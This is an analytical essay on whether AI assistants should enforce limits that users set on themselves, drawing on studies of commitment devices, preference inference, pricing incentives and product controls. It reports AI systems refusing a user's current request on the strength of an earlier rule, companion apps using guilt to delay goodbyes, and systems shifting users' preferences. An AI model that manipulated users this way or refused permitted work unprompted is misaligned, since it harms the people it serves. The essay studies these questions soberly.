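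Choi and colleagues built an AI assistant that asks people what they intend to do, checks their screen every two seconds, and sends a polite notification when they drift away from the task. In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants were off task about 10% of the time with this assistant and 17% with simple reminders of their intention. A language model judged what counted as off task, so the measure was close to what the assistant was designed to reduce. Participants rated their activity as only slightly closer to their intentions with the assistant (4.44 against 4.23).

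The trial suggests that AI can apply limits based on an activity's purpose, which ordinary blockers can't do. It doesn't show that such limits last. The trial's notifications were easy to dismiss, and its few weeks may have been too short to show the decline seen in HabitLab, whose users weakened their rules over about 200 visits.

No published trial seems to have let people set their own limits on a chatbot and then recorded what they did when tempted. In the nearest studies, researchers paid people to give up AI altogether or tested obstacles of their own choosing. Predictions about the student therefore rely on evidence about phones, savings and cigarettes, and there are reasons to think self-set limits would work better with drafts and reasons to think they would work worse.

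One reason to expect worse results is that the student still needs an essay after the assistant refuses. A person who reaches a limit on Instagram gets some free time, and no other app has the same friends on it, whereas a student who reaches a limit on drafts faces several hours of hard work that any of a dozen assistants could do. But people pick up their phones dozens of times a day, while the student is tempted only when an essay is due, perhaps six times a term, and would need 200 essays to weaken a rule as HabitLab's users did.

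In the trial closest to the student's situation, 37 of 51 business students chose to set themselves binding deadlines for class assignments (Ariely and Wertenbroch 2002, cited by Giné and colleagues). The deadlines improved their work, although students didn't always set them at the best times. A deadline requires someone to produce something, which a ban on drafts doesn't. The student could use both by asking the assistant to refuse first drafts and promising to send it an opening paragraph by Tuesday evening. If the student kept that promise, they would already have an opening written by 11 p.m. on Thursday.

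The size of the penalty matters too. Smokers who failed the test lost less money, on average, than they would have spent on six months of cigarettes, but a student who sticks to the rule and then can't write could fail a course. That is a reason to let the student drop the rule with a day's notice. Evidence from phones suggests that this delay can be strict enough for many people, at least when someone has helped them set the limit.

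Students who can change a rule sometimes drop it because they have given in, and sometimes because they no longer want it. The two cases can look alike in HabitLab's records. A user who no longer cared about limiting Facebook and one who planned to resume the next day would both have clicked "no intervention," and only their answers about when to ask again might have distinguished them.

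## Can an assistant tell a lapse from a change of mind?

A student's request for a first draft reads the same whether the student is giving in to temptation, has decided that drafting isn't worth practicing, or has just come home from the hospital. The case for refusing is strongest if the request is a lapse.

A reversal isn't by itself a sign of weakness. According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people who expect to be tempted want ways to limit their own later choices, while people who expect to learn something new do better by staying flexible. The student may expect both to be tempted and to learn something new.

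Watching the student for longer wouldn't necessarily help. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't infer both what people want and how rationally they pursue it from behavior alone. Suppose the student asks for a draft on ten Thursdays in a row. The student could equally be someone who values the drafts and acts sensibly or someone who values writing without help and gives in every time. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about what counts as a mistake.

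### Clues and how they mislead

An assistant with a memory would have more to go on than one message, but each clue has an innocent explanation.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's firm wording | The student expected to be tempted and wanted help. | People also write firmly when they are briefly upset. |
| The rule is four days old | Few people change their goals in four days. | One phone call can change a week's plans. |
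| The request comes at 11 p.m. | The student is tired and wants to stop working. | Some people always work late, and emergencies happen at night too. |
| The student regretted earlier drafts | This one will probably disappoint them too. | Students who were glad of a draft seldom write back to say so. |

A lack of complaints is no more reliable, because people often gave high ratings to conversations that risked leading them away from their own values.

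Instructions can also go out of date without the user mentioning them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models detect when this happens to facts they have stored. In one example, a user enjoys cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant that then plans a bike commute has remembered the cycling but failed to infer that the injury rules it out for now.

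The researchers wrote 400 such cases and tested each in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on it. The best model got 55.2% right overall, and models often accepted the false assumption. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones may do better. But the student's case is harder in one respect, because a broken leg rules out cycling, while a sprained wrist or a switch to another course only makes it less likely that the student still wants the rule.

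The wording of an instruction also doesn't show how committed the person is to it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that two people can state equally clear intentions but differ greatly in their commitment, which current systems rarely take into account. It suggests letting users mark an intention as provisional or commit to only part of it. The assistant could ask on Sunday whether the rule is an experiment or a firm commitment. It would probably learn more from the answer than from guessing on Thursday, and the student would have time to think.

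### Why usage data can't show what people value

A company might hope to learn what people value from large amounts of data on how they use its product. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why this can fail even if the company only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl and might refill it. Refilling the bowl would be fine if it held salad, but if it held potato chips, the guest might be hoping that someone will take it away.

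Their model divides each user into an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each item, such as a post or video, the impulsive side may go straight on to the next. If it doesn't, the forward-looking side decides whether to stay. The forward-looking side also decides whether to visit at all, allowing for the time the impulsive side will waste.

Let v be an item's average value to the forward-looking side, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, there is a chance q that the forward-looking side still wants more, and a chance m that the impulsive side continues regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this second chance "moreishness," after snacks that are hard to stop eating. For someone who visits, the averages are:

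Session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

In each formula, the first term covers the time the user wants to spend, and the second covers any time they stay beyond that. Both kinds of time lengthen a session, but only the first benefits the user.

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. A user with a q of 0.8 and an m of 0 averages five items per session and gets a net benefit of 10. A user with a q of 0.5 and an m of 0.75 also averages five items, but gets a net benefit of only 1. A company that saw only session length couldn't tell these users apart. If it made the second user's content slightly more moreish, raising m to 0.8, sessions would grow to six items and the benefit would fall to zero. With any further increase, the user would stop visiting, so the company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero.

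The model fits the man who talked to ChatGPT about history past midnight better than it fits the student, whose request takes a minute. But a count of the student's requests is ambiguous for the same reason. In the model, the forward-looking side chooses whether to visit, so people who keep coming back probably gain something overall. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how many people use a platform as well as how long they stay. This helps less with an assistant, because the student may open it for help with a difficult article and only then think of asking for a draft.

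Kleinberg and colleagues also recommend asking people whether they were happy with a session, or how much time they would like to spend. Even a small survey could show whether longer sessions tend to be better or worse for users. Break reminders might provide another test. In the model, they can sharply cut moreish use but make little difference to use that isn't very moreish. An assistant could try a short pause for the same purpose, although a student who left might only have switched to a competing assistant.

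The model is built on the assumption that the forward-looking side's preferences are the person's actual ones, so it doesn't show that Sunday's wish should prevail. Sugden, and Rizzo and Whitman, would want an argument for that assumption.

### Do people know why they want help?

When a user's behavior is ambiguous, the assistant can ask, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (January 2026), Lai, Buçinca and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of invented work emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Asked afterward what mattered to them, people ranked urgency first, just ahead of effort. But in their 750 choices, effort mattered most and urgency had no detectable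 effect.

The researchers then tried to predict the choices. A rule that weighted the four factors by what people said mattered was right 57.7% of the time, slightly less than a rule that weighted them equally (58.9%). A rule that used weights from people's behavior was right 61.3% of the time, which is about 27 more correct predictions out of 750 than the first rule. Its weights came from the same set of choices, which probably gave it an advantage.

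Lai and colleagues conclude that writing assistants should learn from what people do instead of relying on settings they fill in. For the student, that would mean giving Sunday's message little weight, but the study doesn't justify doing so. Its participants misjudged why they wanted help, but they weren't in conflict about whether to want it. They also chose between imaginary emails on a single occasion, so the study didn't show whether they later approved of their choices. Whether a smoker smoked last night may be the best predictor of whether they will smoke tonight, but that is no reason to offer a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. The student also correctly predicted Thursday's request in Sunday's message.

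Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that observes what people eat and is meant to learn their preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. They worry that focusing on predicting behavior hides what the predictions miss. A pantry that restocked whatever disappeared fastest might predict a household's snacking perfectly and never learn that the people living there wanted to snack less.

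The email study is more useful as a warning about excuses. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave as they made each choice, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that people mention it partly because it sounds more respectable than wanting to avoid effort, and partly because stressful deadlines are easy to remember. A student who says an essay is due at midnight may sincerely believe that the deadline is why they want help, even if they have known about it for weeks and mainly dread the work. An assistant that treated every deadline as an emergency would miss many lapses.

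### A rule for acting on a guess

An assistant that can't tell which case it faces still has to respond. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that the student has really changed their mind, counting emergencies that Sunday's rule was never meant to cover. Let R be the cost of wrongly refusing and C the cost of wrongly complying. The expected costs are:

Refusing: p × R

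Complying: (1 − p) × C

Complying is at least as good as refusing when p, the probability that the user has changed their mind, is at least C/(R + C), where R is the harm of wrongly refusing and C is the harm of wrongly complying. If R is 6 and C is 3, the threshold is one third. The assistant should then write the draft even if it thinks a lapse is almost twice as likely as a change of mind, because wrongly refusing does twice as much harm as wrongly complying.

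| Situation | R | C | Comply if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's essay is due tonight. | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| A late essay would end the student's degree. | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| The essay isn't due for another week. | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The dyslexic user needs to send an email. | 6 | 0.5 | 8% |

Clues like the time of day may change p only slightly. Suppose the assistant starts by thinking that there is a 40% chance of a real change of mind. If 80% of lapses happen late at night, but so do 60% of real changes of mind, a request at 11 p.m. lowers p to:

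(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 1/3

That is exactly the threshold for the essay due tonight, so refusing and complying both have an expected loss of 2. If answering a question means a loss of 0.5 in time and annoyance for the student, and an honest answer would settle the matter, asking first is much better than guessing. It remains the best option whenever p is between about 8% and 83%. Outside that range, the assistant is already confident enough that asking isn't worth the annoyance.

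The calculation changes if lapsing students say they have changed their minds. If half of them do and receive the draft, the expected loss from asking is 0.5 + (2/3 × 1/2 × 3) = 1.5, which is still less than the expected loss of 2 without asking. If more than three quarters do, asking does more harm than good. "Are you sure?" is easy to answer with a quick yes. "What has changed since Sunday?" is a better question, even if many students will answer "the deadline."

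A longer conversation might draw out more considered answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this kind of conversation in two studies with 30 participants in total. In the larger study, people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. An AI system guessed which features of the behavior mattered to them, suggested others, and asked for their reactions. Across the two studies, the system predicted people's later judgments 9% to 12% more accurately than a version without this discussion. The participants had no essay due and nothing to gain from a convenient answer, so the result is better evidence for a careful conversation well before a deadline than for one late the night before.

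The rule also depends on who estimates R and C. On Sunday, the student might put R at 2 and C at 8, so the assistant should comply only if p is at least 80%. On Thursday, the student might put R at 9 and C at 1, which lowers the threshold to 10%. An assistant that uses either set of figures has already decided which of the student's judgments to trust.

### When the assistant has shaped both wishes

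Suppose the assistant influenced what the student wanted on both days. After a year of instant, polished drafts, the student finds it harder to start from a blank page. They set Sunday's rule only after the assistant said they might find writing alone rewarding. Then neither wish is independent evidence of what the student would want without the assistant.

Carroll and colleagues, who described Alice and her fast food, built a mathematical model of this problem. Developers usually train an AI system with a fixed reward function, which scores how good each outcome is. In the model, the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

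Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him the right material. Bob rates the first exposure at −100. Once it has changed him, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will learn to convert him. Using his original ratings throughout would prevent this, but would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one.

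In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to continue, however miserable he was. The student could have a milder version of this problem if they kept Sunday's rule all term and found that they disliked writing.

Carroll and colleagues note that you can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is good or bad. If the same figures came with a different story, Bob's conversion might look like a teacher winning over a reluctant pupil. Even when they assumed that the AI knew everyone's preferences and how those preferences would change, they found no neat solution. So an assistant that could reliably tell a lapse from a change of mind would still need a principle for deciding which influences to discount.

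The most cautious standard Carroll and colleagues propose is "unambiguous desirability." It lets an AI act only if the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing, whichever of their possible preferences they judged it by. If doing nothing means the student writes alone, a finished draft fails, because the student on Sunday considers it worse than writing alone. A few good questions might pass, since they save time and still give the student practice. The standard is less neutral than it sounds, because treating the absence of help as the default favors Sunday's wish. They acknowledge that it may often leave an AI with nothing it is allowed to do.

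Their model also has no direct way to express a preference about how one's own preferences change, such as a wish not to become someone who can't face a blank page. Kanwal and Tran give such wishes a central place in *Constructive Alignment*, where they act as limits on what an AI may do while it tries to serve someone. One limit requires reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at a later time T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and is high if they would have preferred a readily available alternative.

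The answer can change with T. Suppose the student's dissatisfaction with having accepted the draft is 1 on Friday, 7 on the day of the exam and 2 five years later, and the limit is 4. The draft passes on Friday, fails on exam day and passes after five years. Kanwal and Tran mention judging over a period instead. The average of the three figures is 3.3, which passes, but only because low dissatisfaction on Friday offsets high dissatisfaction on exam day. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure the dissatisfaction, which an assistant would have to predict on Thursday.

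An assistant could also meet this requirement by changing the student's preferences, for example by persuading the student that nobody needs to write anymore. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose a limit on how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. The comparison is sensible, but nobody can observe what this student would have wanted after a year with a tutor.

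They also propose that an AI unsure what someone wants should try to keep that person's options open. If a late essay means failing the course, this may favor writing the draft, because the student can practice next week but can't easily undo a fail. Unambiguous desirability favored not writing it, so two principles that both sound cautious can conflict over the same request.

Asking the student has the same problem, because questions influence people too. "Do you still want to become a better writer?" makes "yes" the more attractive answer. An assistant could at least record who first suggested a rule and give less weight to wishes it prompted. It could also encourage the student to discuss the rule with a friend or tutor before making it strict.

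### The privacy cost of remembering

Most of the clues require the assistant to keep records. To judge whether tonight's request is a lapse, it might store when the student gave in before, what they regretted and what was going wrong at home. That history might embarrass the student if a roommate opened it, and could get them in trouble if a university did.

Personal details can also make an assistant easier to sway. Kelley and Riedl, in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine AI models short profiles of invented users, with details such as age, work and personality. The profiles generally made the models more emotionally validating and more deferential. When users asked for personal advice, the models also became more willing to question how the users had framed the problem. But in long debates, the one model tested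 gave up its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience than when it made generic challenges. A student who describes a terrible week might similarly persuade an assistant to drop an earlier instruction. Because the users were invented and the same AI model played both sides of these debates, it is uncertain how far the results apply to an assistant that remembers a real user's instructions.

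An assistant needs much less information to enforce a limit with a notice period. It can apply a one-day delay without knowing why the student asked, so it has to store only the rule, its end date and any notice the student has given. The student could choose to add a sentence about their reasons.

Even this small record creates a conflict, because a student who can delete the assistant's memory at 11 p.m. can delete the rule too. Delaying deletion by a day would protect the rule, but the company would then keep personal information the student had asked it to erase. Immediate deletion seems better, even though it gives the student another way to avoid the rule.

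## Will companies build assistants that help people use them less?

When an assistant declines to write the student's draft on Thursday, its company turns away work a customer asked for. This may lose or save the company money, depending on how it charges. Companies already sell assistants with reminders, quiet hours and study modes, but adults can dismiss almost all of these with a click.

### How pricing changes the incentive

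Suppose each message costs a company 1 cent in computing, and a user cuts back from 600 messages a month to 300. The prices below are invented.

| How the company earns money | Monthly profit at 600 messages | Monthly profit at 300 messages |
|---|---|---|
| A flat subscription of $20 | $14 | $17 |
| Ads that bring in 1.5 cents per message | $3 | $1.50 |
| A charge of 3 cents per message | $12 | $6 |

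Under a flat subscription, the company gains $3 a month when this user cuts back. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT Adds Break Reminders and Safer Mental Health Responses* made a similar point about OpenAI's first break reminders, noting that longer use of ChatGPT raised the company's computing costs but not its revenue.

The gain can disappear if people who use the assistant less cancel sooner. If 5% of heavy users cancel each month, they stay for 20 months on average and bring in $280 of profit each. Lighter users have to stay about 16.5 months to bring in as much, so the company makes less from them than from heavy users if more than about 6.1% of them cancel each month.

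A subscription business has little reason to prolong a conversation but a strong reason to keep people coming back. OpenAI's own measures fit this pattern. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked," though it tracks return visits. It also expects people who find ChatGPT useful to want it to do more for them and to keep subscribing.

This conflicts with some users' wishes to cut back but not others'. The man who talked about history past midnight could have shorter conversations and still return every day, so OpenAI would lose nothing by its own measure. Someone who turns to a chatbot before every decision wants to return less often, so the company would see that person's success as a failure. The student could be in either position, because asking for comments on each paragraph may take more visits than asking for drafts, but a student who learns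 to write alone may eventually stop visiting.

Advertising makes the conflict sharper. Adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans may see ads, according to OpenAI's *Strong safety protections with ChatGPT for Teens*, while teenagers currently see none. Longer conversations with those adults can now earn OpenAI money as well as cost it money. The effect probably varies by topic, because advertisers will pay more to reach someone choosing a laptop than someone writing about the French Revolution.

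When customers pay by use, the AI company loses revenue each time they do a task themselves instead. The customer may also be an employer that has its own reasons for wanting workers to use AI more. OpenAI's *Setting usage limits for custom roles in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains how companies can cap each worker's weekly use to avoid overspending while leaving enthusiasts room to "drive adoption." An employee who wants to write their own reports may therefore be at odds with both the AI company and their employer.

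### What "No other objectives" covers

OpenAI has also committed to optimizing its models' responses for the user's benefit, in a section of the Model Spec called "No other objectives." In March 2026, it summarized this as a commitment not to optimize for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." This rules out training a model to flatter the student into staying up and chatting, or to hold back half an answer so that the student has to ask again.

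It is less clear what the commitment means for Thursday's draft. Time on the site is acceptable if it benefits the user, but the student has sent conflicting messages about whether a draft is a benefit. A company could sincerely count the draft as helpful because the student asked for it, used it and came back the next week.

The commitment also covers only the model's responses, while much of what keeps people coming back is in other parts of the product. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. Notifications, prices and ad placement can all encourage use without changing the model's replies.

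Even a model trained in good faith, without anyone aiming for engagement, may fall short. OpenAI acknowledged in the same article that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it published tests to track the gaps. Earlier, in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, changed how it used feedback, and began working on better measures of long-term usefulness. People's approval in the moment is a poor guide to what they will endorse later, as the thumbs-up ratings in the study of Claude conversations also suggested.

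Outsiders can test whether a model tries to prolong conversations, but they can't easily see which measures a company uses to choose between two versions of the model. A commercial interest would be hardest to detect in that choice.

### The limits on offer in late 2026

The main controls differ in who sets them and how easily the user can get past them.

| Control | Who sets it | What it does | How to get past it |
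|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | OpenAI | Suggests a break during a long session | Choose "Keep chatting" |
| Quiet Hours in ChatGPT for Teens | A parent | Blocks ChatGPT at chosen times | Unlink the accounts, which alerts the parent |
| Study Hours in ChatGPT for Teens | The teenager or a parent | Starts eligible new chats in study mode | Use a Project, where the setting doesn't apply |
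| Claude break reminder | The user | Appears after a chosen amount of daily use | Snooze or dismiss it |
| Claude quiet hours | The user | Shows a reminder when the user opens Claude | Choose "Continue" |
| Gemini daily limit (unreleased) | A parent | Locks a child out until the limit resets | Unknown |

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for under-18s, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Teenagers get a break reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The report also says teenagers can set Quiet Hours themselves, but OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* mentions only parents setting them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* confirms that teenagers can set Study Hours, but these don't block access.

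ChatGPT for Teens also has homework reminders, which are closer to what the student wanted. When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can steer them toward study mode, which offers hints and questions. A 17-year-old may get this without asking, while an adult student who asked for it on Sunday must rely on the assistant to remember and act on the message. The feature could also mistake a dyslexic teenager's request to correct the spelling in an essay they wrote alone for an attempt to avoid the work.

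Anthropic offers adults more control over timing. In July 2026 it launched Reflect, a dashboard that summarizes a person's Claude conversations over the past 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), the dashboard shows when people use Claude and for what. It also includes occasional questions, such as which task the user would like to keep doing alone even though Claude would be quicker, which for the student would be writing first drafts.

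That is a good question, but the user's answer may have no effect later in the week. Anthropic promises that the information in a person's reflection stays there and isn't used for anything else. This protects privacy, but it may also keep Claude from bringing up the answer when the student asks for a draft. Letting the user turn an answer into a standing instruction would solve this without Anthropic using the rest of the data.

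Reflect also suggests ways to use Claude more effectively, such as starting a Project to avoid explaining the same background again. InternetUA's *Дзеркало звичок. У Claude з’явилася функція Reflect із персональною статистикою користування* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, points out that this ties people's daily work more closely to Claude and makes them less likely to switch to a competitor. A dashboard that helps some people cut back can therefore lead others to delegate more.

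Google may soon add a stricter limit, but only for children. In November 2026, *Google could soon let parents set daily Gemini time limits* (Oberoi, 2026) reported finding text in Google's app for a screen that tells children they have reached a limit their parent set. At the time, parents could only allow Gemini or block it. Google had not released the feature and may never do so. The text also doesn't show whether the limit would apply to Gemini inside other apps, such as Google Messages.

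### Can adults set a limit they can't dismiss?

None of the published controls for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini seems to let an adult set a limit that they can't dismiss immediately. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* says of the two features, "Neither is a hard lock." ChatGPT's parental controls end when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. A parent may be able to send a new invitation after that, but an account holder who accepted it could unlink the accounts at any time.

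Companies already have the technology to offer a firmer option. They block adults who have used up their plan's allowance, and employers can cap their workers' use. Anthropic's help page distinguishes the limits people choose for themselves from plan limits, which control the company's costs and do stop people from using the assistant.

Plan limits can discourage breaks. In its guidance for a government version of Claude, Anthropic advises people to finish long work in one sitting, because the first message after a break can use much more of their allowance. If consumer plans work the same way, someone who follows a break reminder may have less of their allowance left when they resume.

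Companies can have good reasons to let users override their own limits. A company may think that a user's current request should take priority over an earlier plan, and these controls remind adults of their plans while letting them decide. A paying customer who is locked out an hour before a deadline will also complain, and may blame the company for what happens next. So we can't infer from a "Continue" button that a company is protecting its revenue.

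But a company could make the option firmer without locking anyone in permanently. It could let users choose to delay any loosening of their quiet hours until the next day, as with the phone limits that most participants in Allcott and colleagues' study kept for weeks. Under the parental controls, a teenager can escape Quiet Hours by unlinking the accounts, but the parent finds out. OpenAI could likewise let adults have ChatGPT tell a friend when they abandon a limit. It already lets adults name a Trusted Contact, whom it may alert to a serious concern about suicide, so it has some of the necessary technology.

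The student asked for a limit on one kind of help, and neither change would provide that. Parents can turn off voice or image generation for a teenager, but nobody can switch off first drafts while keeping comments on paragraphs. An adult who wants that has to rely on an instruction in the chat or in the assistant's memory, and can withdraw it in the next message.

### Emotional reliance and long goodbyes

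Companies have the most obvious reason to limit use when people become attached to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how the company defines and tests for "emotional reliance." It looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. That is roughly 1.2 million of the about 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

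OpenAI worked with clinicians to define good and bad replies, retrained its default model, and tested the result on conversations it had picked for their difficulty. Three comparisons favored the new model:

| Test | Result for emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | About 80% fewer undesired replies than before the update |
| Experts' ratings of 507 replies | 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model |
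| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% for the earlier GPT-5 |

These are large improvements by OpenAI's own standards. The experts' smaller figure is probably a better guide than the automated score. It uses a different comparison, though, and experts who graded replies on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All three tests measure only what the model wrote, so they don't show whether people became less attached afterward or spent more time with friends.

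In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who says they prefer talking to AI over real people, ChatGPT tells them that it is there to add to what they get from people, and that they deserve connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question, and the answer could help the user, but asking it also keeps the conversation going.

OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models, which makes it harder to ignore before a release. But its definition of emotional reliance leaves out a student who has plenty of friends and isn't particularly fond of the assistant, so a model could pass all of these tests while writing all of that student's essays.

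Some companion apps behave much worse. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp had an AI model play the user in conversations with six popular apps and collected 1,200 farewells to see how the apps replied. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something interesting the user would miss, and some described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

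The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral farewell. People stayed because they were curious or angry rather than because they enjoyed the chat. Many of the extra messages were therefore questions or complaints, but a company that counted only messages would record them as a success.

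The results concern apps that sell companionship, so they don't show that ChatGPT or Claude would do the same. Most people also send few or no messages after a neutral goodbye, so 14 times as many may still be only a few. Still, Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to work this way.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the first laws to require break reminders from chatbots. It applies to "companion chatbots," which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break, and that they are talking to AI, at least every three hours of continuing use. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that both edits essays and comforts people is harder to classify.

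ChatGPT for Teens goes further by reminding teenagers after 90 minutes. It also counts use over a three-hour period, so someone who keeps leaving and coming back may still get a reminder. In July 2026, OpenAI described more frequent reminders as a way to encourage healthy habits while leaving teenagers free to use AI for learning.

An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging engagement. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. It would have been hard to enforce because useful answers also encourage people to come back.

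New York requires companion services to tell all users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. This ban could cover extreme emotional pressure, but probably not a single message that makes a user feel guilty for leaving.

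None of these laws requires a company to let adults set limits, to make those limits hard to remove, or to honor an instruction like Sunday's. A lawmaker who wanted to help the student could require companies only to offer limits with a delay, and let users choose their own. This would be less paternalistic than a compulsory reminder because it would affect only people who asked for it.

### Agents that work in the background

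Time limits can reduce people's reliance on an assistant only while they are looking at it. Agents carry out tasks on their own, so people can rely on them without looking. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that its agent could book a doctor's appointment or summarize an inbox while the user was outside the app. Newer agents need even less attention. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, often without waiting for a request. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, 2026, Fortune reported that month. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by late October, CNA reported.

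Suppose the student connects an agent to the university's course site and tells it to draft each essay as soon as the lecturer assigns it. The drafts arrive in a folder, so the student may spend only five minutes a month with the agent, never see a break reminder, and still write nothing alone all term.

The agent also changes when the student is tempted. In the chat, the student has to ask for each draft, so an assistant can mention Sunday's rule every time. With the agent, the student asks once in September, when no essay is due, and every later draft arrives automatically. To stick to the plan, the student then has to delete a finished draft at 11 p.m., which is probably harder than not asking for one.

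Companies could count delegated tasks as well as minutes. A monthly summary might show how many emails the agent wrote, how many the user changed before sending, and how many purchases the user approved without opening the details. These numbers would also need interpretation. Someone with an injured wrist may be glad to delegate every email. Another user may delegate only one task a month, but it may be the one they most wanted to learn.

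Permissions limit this kind of reliance better than timers do. A user can decline to connect an email account, or let the agent collect sources but not write text. ChatGPT's parental controls already let parents stop ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, from visiting websites with its built-in browser. Quiet Hours also apply to ChatGPT Work, but it is unclear from OpenAI's description whether a task started before the cutoff keeps running after it.

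Agents also give companies less financial reason to encourage restraint. A company that charges for each task earns more when people delegate more, however little time they spend using the agent. Even with a flat subscription, people who rely on an agent to manage their email, calendar and shopping are less likely to cancel.

### Does trust make up for lost use?

Companies might still profit from helping people cut back if it makes those people trust them more. A student whose assistant keeps its word about drafts may be more willing to use it for more important things, such as job applications and medical questions.

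The farewell study offers some evidence that pressuring users to stay can hurt a company. In a final experiment, the tactics that kept people talking also made them feel more manipulated, more inclined to leave the app and more likely to criticize it to others. Clingy or coercive replies had the worst effects. But participants only reported what they intended to do, and people who say they will quit an app often don't. A subtler tactic that users don't notice might also increase use without causing resentment.

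Offering a firm limit may also cost a company little, because few people are likely to choose one. Most people turned down the locked savings accounts and the smoking deposits. If only a minority of subscribers set limits on drafts, the company would lose little usage and might keep some customers who would otherwise have deleted the app in frustration. Character.AI could easily have lost the teenagers who kept deleting and reinstalling its app.

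Competition is the first reason companies might not build these assistants. If one assistant refuses at 11 p.m., the student can get the draft from another and may not come back. The first company then loses a user to a competitor that did nothing to help the student use AI less. A common standard for applying the student's limit across assistants would reduce this problem, but competing companies would have to share information about what their customers are trying to give up.

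Trust is also slow to build and hard to measure, whereas a fall in weekly visits shows up within days. A manager who sees fewer visits after launching a strict limit can't easily tell satisfied users who need less help from dissatisfied ones who have left. Users can't easily tell which companies to trust either, because a company that quietly optimizes for return visits can publish the same promises as one that doesn't. *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that when the product launched, experts said OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products are accepted without scrutiny.

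Apple and Google set a precedent in 2018, when public pressure led them to add screen-time tools to their phones even though both companies profit when people use apps. But the pressure wasn't enough to make the tools strict. By default, an iPhone user who reaches a limit can ignore it for the rest of the day.

Assistants seem likely to follow the same path, with strict limits for children and reminders for adults. Subscription companies could go further, because a customer who asks for less help costs less to serve and may stay subscribed just as long. Free services with ads and agents that charge by the task are less likely to help people use them less.

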